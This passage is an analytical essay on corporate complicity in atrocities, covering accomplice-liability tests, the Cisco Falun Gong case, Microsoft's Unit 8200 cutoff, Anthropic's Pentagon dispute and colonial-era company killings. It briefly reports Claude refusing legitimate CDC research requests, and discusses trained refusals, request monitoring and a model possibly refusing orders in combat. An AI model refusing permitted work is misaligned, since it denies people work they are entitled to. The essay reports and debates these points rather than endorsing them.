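Suppose an oil executive asks an army to secure a field, knowing that it will bomb the villages there. He wants the oil and would be just as happy if the villagers moved away unharmed. A court using the knowledge test could convict him, but one using a strict purpose test would probably acquit him because he did not want the bombing.

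In a similar American case, *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009), southern Sudanese plaintiffs sued a Canadian oil company over attacks during the same civil war. The federal appeals court in New York applied the purpose test and ruled for the company because the evidence did not show that Talisman had wanted the attacks.

The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda used a knowledge test for accomplices, as the British court had in the Tesch case. The Cour de cassation adopted one too in a 2021 ruling on Lafarge, holding that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' aims. The International Criminal Court (ICC) statute's rule on aiding and abetting refers to purpose, but another clause covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends.

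The best argument for the purpose test is that companies in a dictatorship often know that the government tortures people, so under a knowledge test a telephone company or a bank could become an accomplice just by serving the police as it serves everyone else. Courts can avoid this by requiring knowledge of a specific crime and help that made a real difference to it. The purpose test has a worse problem. It would acquit many of the companies whose help mattered most, because companies mostly want sales or access to land and seldom care whether anyone dies.

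### Why the International Criminal Court cannot try companies

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. During the 1998 negotiations, France proposed letting the court try companies too. Many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law, and the delegates could not agree on a common rule in time. The ICC is also meant to act only when national courts are unwilling or unable to prosecute, and a country whose law did not allow it to prosecute companies would always have counted as unable.

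The ICC can still try executives, but only for crimes committed since July 2002, which excludes most of the alleged crimes in Block 5A. Neither Syria nor China is a member, which further limits its jurisdiction. Because France is a member, the court could in principle try a French citizen for crimes in Syria, but it would normally leave the case to the French courts while they were dealing with it.

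### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The Chinese Communist Party banned Falun Gong, a fast-growing spiritual movement, in 1999. Thirteen Chinese followers and one American, Charles Lee, sued Cisco in California in 2011. They allege that the party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track followers through their internet use, and that Chinese engineers could not build it. According to the complaint, Cisco won contracts for the work, and its engineers in San Jose designed tools that recognised Falun Gong members by their online activity. Cisco also allegedly advertised its products, in brochures at Chinese trade shows, as useful for the *douzheng*, the party's violent campaign against the movement.

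The plaintiffs say that officials used the information while torturing people. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes one example, in which officials confronted a man with his emails and the website he had anonymously created, and poured ice water over him.

If these allegations are true, Cisco would very likely fail a knowledge test, and perhaps even a purpose test, because the plaintiffs say it promised to serve the campaign's aims. But no trial has tested the evidence, and the judges assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the lawsuit could go ahead. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, describes the sales as lawful exports that Commerce Department rules permitted. An Associated Press investigation reported by WSOC-TV found that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's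 surveillance state. Neither the export rules nor that finding settles what Cisco knew.

The main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil suit over a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not itself create a right to sue, but that judges could cautiously recognise such rights for well-defined violations of international law.

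Three later Supreme Court rulings, listed in White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), made the ATS much less useful against companies. In 2013 the Court required a strong connection to the United States, and in 2018 it ruled out suits against foreign companies. In 2021 it held that general corporate decisions made in America were not a sufficient connection. The case against Cisco had a chance of surviving these limits because the company was American and had allegedly designed the system in California.

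Lee also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA) of 1991. This law expressly lets victims sue, including American citizens, who cannot sue under the ATS. But it applies only to an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign state. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that both statutes allowed suits against accomplices, and Cisco appealed.

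### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). It held by six votes to three that courts may not create any new right to sue under the ATS. People can still sue under it only for three wrongs known to eighteenth-century lawyers: piracy, violating a promise of safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors. Because there is no right to sue over torture itself, there is also none over helping a torturer.

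Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons for the majority: only Congress should create rights to sue, and suits over abuses abroad can damage foreign relations. An American court would have to find that Chinese officials had committed torture before it could find Cisco liable. She also noted that the Supreme Court had never recognised a new claim under its 2004 test.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that Congress and the State Department had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years. China had objected to an earlier lawsuit but not to this one. She thought judges should deal with diplomatic risks case by case, and pointed out that lower courts had found valid claims even if the Supreme Court had not. According to a study she cited, people had filed only 300 suits under the ATS by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

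Sotomayor is more persuasive on the history. The majority kept the three old offences because the Congress of 1789 probably had them in mind, but in 1795 the attorney general thought the statute also covered Americans who had joined a French attack on a British colony in Sierra Leone. Her argument about diplomacy is weaker than it looks, since the US government sided with Cisco and argued that such suits would always endanger foreign policy.

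The vote on the TVPA was eight to one. The majority reasoned that the law does not mention aiding and abetting, and that to "subject" someone to torture means more than helping the torturer. Sotomayor, the only dissenter, thought that a company that equips a torture chamber, for example, plainly subjects the victims to torture even if its staff never touch them.

The ruling therefore decided who may sue and left open whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege. It may still prevent other victims from suing companies under the ATS. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) notes that nearly all ATS claims against companies accused them of aiding and abetting. Within weeks, CACI (2026), an American military contractor, cited the decision in its appeal in another ATS case.

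Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief against Cisco, argues that the decision clears the way for American companies to help repressive governments. He acknowledges that victims can still try suing in state or foreign courts. American prosecutors can also still act, as they did against Lafarge. But they could prosecute Lafarge because it had paid designated terrorist organisations, and the same law would not cover sales to the Chinese police.

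### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations also has a standard for companies, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should find out whether its products or business partners contribute to abuses and use its influence to prevent them. If it has too little influence, it should consider ending the relationship. A supplier's influence depends partly on its contract, and AI companies and military customers have argued over their contracts too. The official commentary favours a knowledge test for complicity and advises companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal matter wherever they operate.

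No court can punish a company for ignoring the principles, which were already in place when Lafarge paid Islamic State. PAX says the Lundin trial is leading companies to change how they assess risks in conflict zones. PAX has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because executives have more reason to worry about ten years in prison than about a standard nobody enforces.

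## AI and cloud companies that restricted a military customer

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should use its influence over a customer that may be abusing people. Two recent disputes partly show how much influence a technology supplier has over an army. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud and AI services. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and the government responded by excluding it from military contracts. Neither is an atrocity case on the evidence so far. Microsoft's findings concerned surveillance, and the American courts ruled on procurement law and constitutional rights, not on any harm done with Anthropic's models.

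### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The system started operating in 2022 and took in millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

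The most serious allegations concerned how the military used the recordings. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) summarises claims that the unit used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and that the military used stored information to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them after the fact.

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations with help from technical consultants. It said its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Executives reportedly feared that staff in Israel had concealed the truth about the project (Arab News, *Microsoft launches probe after Israeli mass surveillance claims*, 2025). If staff did conceal it, head office could not have enforced its terms until journalists reported the project.

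Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled a set of services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands (WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025)). AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) goes further, reporting that Microsoft had determined that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. The first account is safer, because the review was still under way and Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence Smith described does not show that the services were used to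 choose bombing targets, which remains an allegation.

Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. Amnesty International noted that it also kept supplying the ministry with other products, some for military purposes. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group that had held a sit-in in Smith's office, claimed the decision as a success but thought it far too narrow. One of its organisers said "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact, according to TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*.

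Microsoft had the technical means to act because the recordings were on its own servers. It also had a contractual reason to act, since it told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service, according to people quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). But it did not use these powers for three years, while head office did not know, or did not ask, what was in the storage.

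Microsoft could withdraw from the surveillance but had little power to stop it. Israel could hardly have forced an American company to keep serving it from the Netherlands, but it did not need to, because any large cloud provider can store audio files. Seven weeks passed between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's decision, which was probably enough time to copy the recordings elsewhere.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

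US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision.

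The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points, but the government did not dispute most of the facts when it had the chance. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

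Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mainly gave practical reasons in his emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so the Pentagon was right to see the company's refusal as more than a technical warning.

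Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. His account is the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during a battle. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

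By November 2026 Michael was describing the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This does not match the court record, in which the parties disagreed over only two uses.

### Control over a model after delivery

Unlike Microsoft, which could switch off a customer's storage, Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic handed over a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and after that it could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program scored each request for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

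The two restrictions therefore existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper, much as Microsoft's head office did. Anthropic could then have gone to court or refused to supply the next model.

Training gives a developer a different kind of control, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them wherever it runs. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because they were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

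The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before installing it, and the Pentagon could keep an old one for as long as it liked, which protected it against unwanted changes. But old models soon fall behind newer ones, so a customer that wants the best system has to keep getting new models from the developer.

### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one assumed the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

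Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

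Changing supplier would have been much simpler. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The ban on doing business with Anthropic also threatened its income from companies whose work with it was unrelated to the military. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban.

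The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It could fairly easily have made Anthropic hand over an existing model without contractual limits, but it would have had more difficulty making unwilling researchers train a new one well.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. The military still used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. According to news reports, the National Security Agency also started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is especially good at finding security flaws. A state that punishes a supplier may continue to depend on it until it finds a replacement.

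### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The courts' final rulings disagreed too, partly because the laws differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains:

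| Question | Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, the error was harmless |
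| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the second piece of evidence as Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. If this refers to the incident in the California case, the description is much stronger than the record there supports.

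The majority was right that training can limit what a military does with a model. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model, and people could die if it refused an order in combat. But every such model carries these risks, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause also would not have removed refusals that Anthropic had already trained into the model.

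The wording of the law partly supports the majority's interpretation, because "any person" plainly includes an American company with no hostile intent. But the law refers to acts such as sabotage, adding unwanted functions and extracting data. Although a trained refusal might count as an unwanted function, an openly negotiated contract term does not fit any of these descriptions well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required malicious intent. Lin's explanation of the Pentagon's motive is also more convincing, because Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement and the Pentagon kept negotiating with a supplier it had just called a threat.

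On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. There was no news of a decision by early December.

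For now, the California injunction blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic has survived the exclusion, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. However, Lin's orders had protected the company from the wider measures since March, so its success is not evidence that those measures would have been harmless.

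### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over Amodei. If every supplier adds its own conditions, the limits on a war will depend partly on which company won the contract. A different executive might use the same power to withhold weapons from a country defending itself.

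Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that the military needs to know its tools will work, and that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This objection would be strong against a company that could shut down a system during an operation, but it is weaker against fixed terms that the customer knew before buying. Thayer also accepts that a company may "decline its business".

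A supplier can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit because the government's lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret. The people who wrote surveillance laws may also not have anticipated what a new technology can do, as Amodei argued. And a company that knowingly helps a customer commit a crime may later face an accomplice claim like the one against Cisco. It would be unfair to hold suppliers responsible for what they help to do while denying them the right to refuse.

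The democratic argument also depends on the people affected being able to vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so an Israeli government's mandate gives them no say over who records their calls. Americans could vote against a president who spied on them, if they found out. Most people an American autonomous weapon might kill would be foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

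The supplier has the better case when it states its limits in advance and lets the customer leave, as Anthropic did. Microsoft's decision was also justified, because it acted on evidence that a customer had broken existing terms. The state is entitled to buy from someone else, but trying to cut a company off from its private customers punishes it for refusing and gives all other suppliers a reason to agree.

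But the right to refuse may achieve little. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from seeking another company's model for the same purposes. If the Pentagon gets its "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, its suppliers will also lose the kind of contractual grounds that Microsoft used to restrict Unit 8200.

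## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody has shown that Microsoft's services or Anthropic's models contributed to a mass atrocity. The other companies were much more closely involved in one, though their roles ranged from commanding an invasion to selling equipment. The deaths also related to their business in different ways. Deaths are an aim when someone wants the victims gone, a means when killing some people helps to control the others or take what they have, and a by-product when they result from work, taxes or sales that would have gone on in the same way if everyone had lived.

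| Case | Source of authority | Who used the force | Aim, means or by-product | Who profited | What ended or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC on Banda | Dutch charter, military commissions and contracts made under threat | The Company's soldiers and mercenaries | A means to the nutmeg monopoly, and arguably an aim | The Company and its investors | The conquest succeeded, and reports reached the Republic afterwards |
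| English Company in Bengal | English charter, conquest and a Mughal grant | Indian tax officials, backed by the Company's army | By-product of collecting tax in a drought | The Company, some of its staff and the British state | Good harvests, then a financial crisis that brought in Parliament |
| Rubber companies in the Congo | Leopold's decrees and concessions | Company sentries and the Force Publique | Killing was a means of terror, but most deaths were a by-product | Leopold, shareholders and agents | Exhausted vines, revolts and an international campaign |
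| IG Farben at Auschwitz | A hiring agreement with the SS | The SS and Kapos, under pressure from Farben's foremen | By-product for Farben, though the SS meant to kill the sick | The SS, while Farben lost money | The Red Army's advance |
| Tesch and Zyklon B | Ordinary sales | The SS | An aim of the SS and a by-product of the firm's sales | The firm and the manufacturers | Germany's defeat and an employee's report |
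| Lafarge in Syria | None beyond ownership of the plant | Islamic State and other armed groups | No court has linked the payments to particular deaths | The armed groups and, the court found, Lafarge | Islamic State seized the plant, and the press reported the payments later |
| Lundin in Sudan | A Sudanese oil concession | The Sudanese army and a militia | Allegedly a means of securing the oil field | Allegedly the company | A complaint by PAX and a Swedish investigation |
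| Cisco in China | Ordinary sales | Chinese officials | The claims concern torture, allegedly a means of suppressing Falun Gong | Cisco | A lawsuit by the alleged victims |

The companies near the top of the table had much more authority than those near the bottom. Moving down the table, the killers more often worked for someone else, and the dispute shifts from what the company did to what its managers knew. Banda is the only case where there is a serious argument that the company itself wanted a people gone. The table is also in rough date order, so the trend may have more to do with the growth of strong states than with the companies themselves.

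### Four patterns and the cases that break them

Most of the investors who profited lived far from the victims, and the reports they received could leave out a great deal. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, notes that the Free State's records largely omit the people killed in its punitive expeditions, which officials called *promenades*, or walks. Distance makes it easier to keep collecting dividends, but Max Faust, who ran Farben's building site at Auschwitz, knew about the beatings there and defended them. The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company were also an ocean away from the people who supplied its furs, but the company had good reason to keep those people alive.

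Pay tied to output better explains the violence in the Congo, where agents earned commission on rubber. Roes adds that an official's promotion, and whether his supplies arrived on time, could depend on how much revenue he raised. But he rejects the idea that agents were simply maximising their income. Some of the violence was sadistic, and men who knew nobody would punish them used their power for sex, revenge or private gain. The population also fell severely outside the rubber areas, where there was no rubber commission to earn. In the Lower Congo, the state mainly demanded food and porters. At Auschwitz, the work was lethal even though Farben paid for prisoners by the day, regardless of how much they produced.

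Edmund Morel blamed the violence in the Congo Free State on monopoly. He argued that by claiming the rubber forests, the state had replaced mutually beneficial trade with compulsion, which required violence. Roes thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the authorities under Belgian rule later used equal coercion to make people grow cotton, without the same terror. In his account, the rubber system was so violent partly because the state had too few people to supervise work scattered through a huge forest. Its officials resorted to hostages, raids and armed guards in the villages, methods they copied from the slave and ivory traders of the eastern Congo.

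Lafarge is a different kind of counterexample. It had competitors, and its payments to armed groups helped keep Turkish cement out of the region. Monopoly seems most dangerous when the company also controls the people who produce the goods, so they cannot sell to anyone else or leave.

In the last pattern, states granted power and then failed to supervise its use. Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that chartered companies let governments project power cheaply and deny responsibility when it suited them. Some companies also acquired parts of their countries' national debt, which made governments reluctant to confront them. In the Congo, Leopold spent money on his imperial projects while the courts and administration in the interior lacked funds.

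Yet Brussels was selective in its neglect, and it supervised revenue closely. A decree of November 1903 limited forced labour to forty hours a month for each adult, but its complicated method of converting hours into produce left officials room to demand more, and the administration made clear that revenue should keep rising. Senior officials could be as brutal as any company agent. When people from Inongo cut down rubber vines, a state district commissioner, Jules Jacques, told his subordinate to warn them that if they did it again, he would "exterminate them to the last man". At Auschwitz the state was directly involved through the SS, whose involvement made Farben's prisoners less safe.

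None of the four patterns fits every case. A more reliable pattern is that the people who set the quotas, taxes or pace of work did not bear the financial loss from the deaths that followed. A rubber agent on a three-year contract would leave before the district ran out of healthy men. The Council in Calcutta damaged the Company's future revenue, but most of its members expected to retire to Britain. Farben got replacements for workers who died at the same daily rate. Banda fits least well, because the VOC had to replace the islanders with slaves, although it evidently thought the monopoly was worth the expense.

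### The people who carried it out

Each of these operations depended on many people. Tax collection in Bengal relied on Indian officials and a large army, and the rubber companies needed clerks and steamer crews as well as sentries and soldiers. At Monowitz, the SS could not have controlled the prisoners without Kapos and foremen. Even Tesch's firm, which had no direct contact with victims, needed typists and bookkeepers, some of whom knew the gas was being used to kill people.

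Employers had ways of making refusal less likely. ABIR used sentries who were strangers to the villagers. The Free State filled much of its early army with prisoners of war whom it described as liberated slaves. According to Roes, some auxiliaries may have been local men who had to choose between hunting their neighbours and being hunted themselves. Europeans were hard to recruit because many died and the pay was modest, so the state kept officials who had already disgraced themselves.

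Some of the people involved protested or mutinied. Local officials in Bengal asked the Council to waive taxes, but it usually refused. A group of German workers at Auschwitz protested about the beatings. Neither protest is known to have saved many lives. The Force Publique's mutinies had a larger effect. Roes writes that, together with armed resistance, they kept sizeable regions out of the Free State's control. This may have spared people there from the rubber tax, although living among mutinous soldiers was not safe.

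Whole companies could refuse too. Major German firms turned down Himmler's offers of camp labour until other workers became scarce.

Insiders disclosed what was happening in at least five of the eight cases: Banda, Bengal, the Congo, Tesch and Lafarge. In all of these but the Congo, the disclosure came too late to help the victims. The reports on Banda and the letter about rice trading in Bengal appeared when the worst was over. Tesch's employee went to the British after the war, and Lafarge's former workers filed their complaint after Islamic State had taken the plant.

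The Congo is the exception, because former state officials, travellers and especially missionaries spoke out while the rubber system was still operating. Morel had worked for a shipping line that carried its cargo. The campaign still took many years, and the companies were running out of rubber by the time they gave up their concessions.

The victims probably did more to limit the harm in the Congo than the people who worked for the system did. They fled, cut down vines, killed sentries and revolted, and many later testified before the commission of inquiry. Roes argues that the force needed to suppress them exposed Leopold's promises of civilisation as empty and gave the campaigners much of their evidence. Resistance was extremely dangerous because officials often responded with greater terror.

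These cases understate how effective refusal can be, because they exclude any atrocity that people prevented by refusing to take part. Disclosure also mattered after the killing stopped. Without the testimony of Tesch's employees, there would have been little evidence of what he knew, and a company that used obedient AI instead of clerks would have had no such witnesses.

### How a count of government killing treats companies

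Rummel's definition of democide covers some private killing, and he applies it very broadly. In *Pre-Twentieth Century Democide*, he estimates that slave traders may have murdered nearly 17 million Africans over five centuries. He counts these deaths because governments approved of slavery or took part in it, although many of the traders worked for their own profit.

Rummel treats company killing in the same way. In October 1740, during a massacre of the Chinese inhabitants of Batavia, the authorities confined them inside the walls, took away even their kitchen knives and gave weapons to mobs. About 10,000 people died in the city, and VOC troops killed others who had escaped to the countryside. Rummel attributes the massacre to "the Dutch" and names the Company only as the employer of those troops. He also estimates that at least ten million colonial subjects died in forced labour that served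 "private greed or state power", but he does not divide the deaths between the two.

For the twentieth century, Rummel has a more precise test, designed for warlords and rebel armies. In *The Horde of Centi-Kilo Murderers*, he defines a quasi-state as a body that is in fact sovereign over a defined and fairly stable territory, though other states do not recognise it. Collecting taxes or conscripting soldiers can be evidence of this sovereignty. He counts the warlord states of China as quasi-states, but not the Algerian rebels who fought France from 1954 to 1962.

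He does not apply the test to chartered companies, but it sorts them reasonably well. The English Company in Bengal passes, since it had an army, a territory and the land revenue. The VOC passes on Banda after 1621, but its status is doubtful before that, when it held some of the islands and was fighting for others. ABIR is borderline. It had a defined territory and police powers and collected a tax in rubber, but it relied on the state's soldiers to put down revolts, so it was probably not sovereign. IG Farben clearly fails, because it had no power to govern anyone.

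Until 2005 Rummel attributed only 870,000 deaths in the twentieth century to European colonial governments. After studying the Congo Free State, he concluded that he had missed most colonial deaths. *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (Rummel 2005) added 50 million colonial deaths, including ten million for Leopold's Congo, and 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine under Mao, which he had previously left out. These changes raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million.

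The sum is correct, but the colonial figure in it is weak. The total covers 1900 to 1999, but the Free State existed from 1885 to 1908. If the ten million deaths were spread evenly over those 24 years, only about 3.75 million would fall in the twentieth century. Ten million is also Hochschild's estimate of how far the population fell, not a count of killings. The email doesn't break down the other 40 million deaths, which make up 15 per cent of the new total.

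Rummel was clearly right that 870,000 was too low, given the likely toll of violence, hunger and disease in the Congo alone, but the new figure is largely guesswork.

### Filing the Congo deaths

The Congo shows how much a count depends on the rule for sorting deaths. Suppose that ten million people died, as Rummel estimates, and that a quarter of them died in company concessions. No record supports this quarter, which serves only to make the arithmetic visible. The same deaths can then be filed in five ways:

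| Rule for filing a death | State | Private | Mixed | Private share of Rummel's 262 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By who granted the power | 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By who ran the territory | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 0 | 1.0 per cent |
| By who owned the company, with half to the state | 8.75 million | 1.25 million | 0 | 0.5 per cent |
| With a separate class for concessions | 7.5 million | 0 | 2.5 million | 0 |
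| By treating the Free State as Leopold's private business | 0 | 10 million | 0 | 3.8 per cent |

The private share of the Congo's deaths ranges from none to all depending on the rule used to assign them, even though the evidence about who died and why stays the same. The ownership rule assumes that the state typically held half the shares in a concession company, as it did in ABIR. If half of the deaths occurred in concessions instead of a quarter, the private figure under the second rule would double to five million. Sanderson's estimate of a population loss of one to five million would cut every figure for the Congo by at least half.

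Each rule has some merit. Classifying deaths by who granted the power takes into account that ABIR could not have demanded rubber as a tax without Leopold's decrees. Classifying them by who ran the territory shows where company agents gave the daily orders, but leaves out the soldiers the state sent to help them. Treating the Free State as a private business is defensible, though it sounds perverse, because the Belgian parliament had no say in its laws and Leopold took much of the profit. The mixed class is the most accurate for the concessions, but it would be easy to abuse, because anyone who wanted to spare the state or the companies could put the deaths there.

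Even if every colonial death in Rummel's revised count were reclassified as private, the private share of the world total would be only about 19 per cent, and that figure depends on his doubtful estimate of 50 million colonial deaths. Most of the killing he records was done by governments such as Mao's, Stalin's and Hitler's, which did not need companies to do it. The choice of classification rule matters far more for explaining the Congo or judging who was responsible there than for comparing states with companies over the century.

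### Were the companies arms of the state?

If the companies were arms of the state, the division between state and private killing still holds, because the deaths they caused count as state killings. *King Leopold's Ghost*, a post on the philosopher Stephen Hicks's website that shares its title with Hochschild's book, makes a simple version of this argument. It argues that Leopold could have robbed and murdered many people as a private citizen, but access to state power let him do incomparably more harm.

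The English courts once took a similar view of the East India Company, treating its authority as the king's. In 1683 the Company was in court against Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had tried to trade in Asia without its licence. His side complained that the Company's powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* explains that the Company won on the ground that the king alone controlled the trade, as he controlled war and peace.

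This view is right that none of these companies killed on a large scale without powers from a government or the help of an armed force. It is less convincing about who made the decisions. The States General did not plan the conquest of Lontor, and Parliament did not set the tax demand in Bengal, which the Company had acquired by conquest and by grant from a Mughal emperor. Leopold became sovereign of the Congo by using a private association and explorers he had hired.

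The argument can also become circular. If any company that receives power from a state becomes part of that state, then governments are responsible for all mass murder by definition, and no evidence could show that a private company had committed it.

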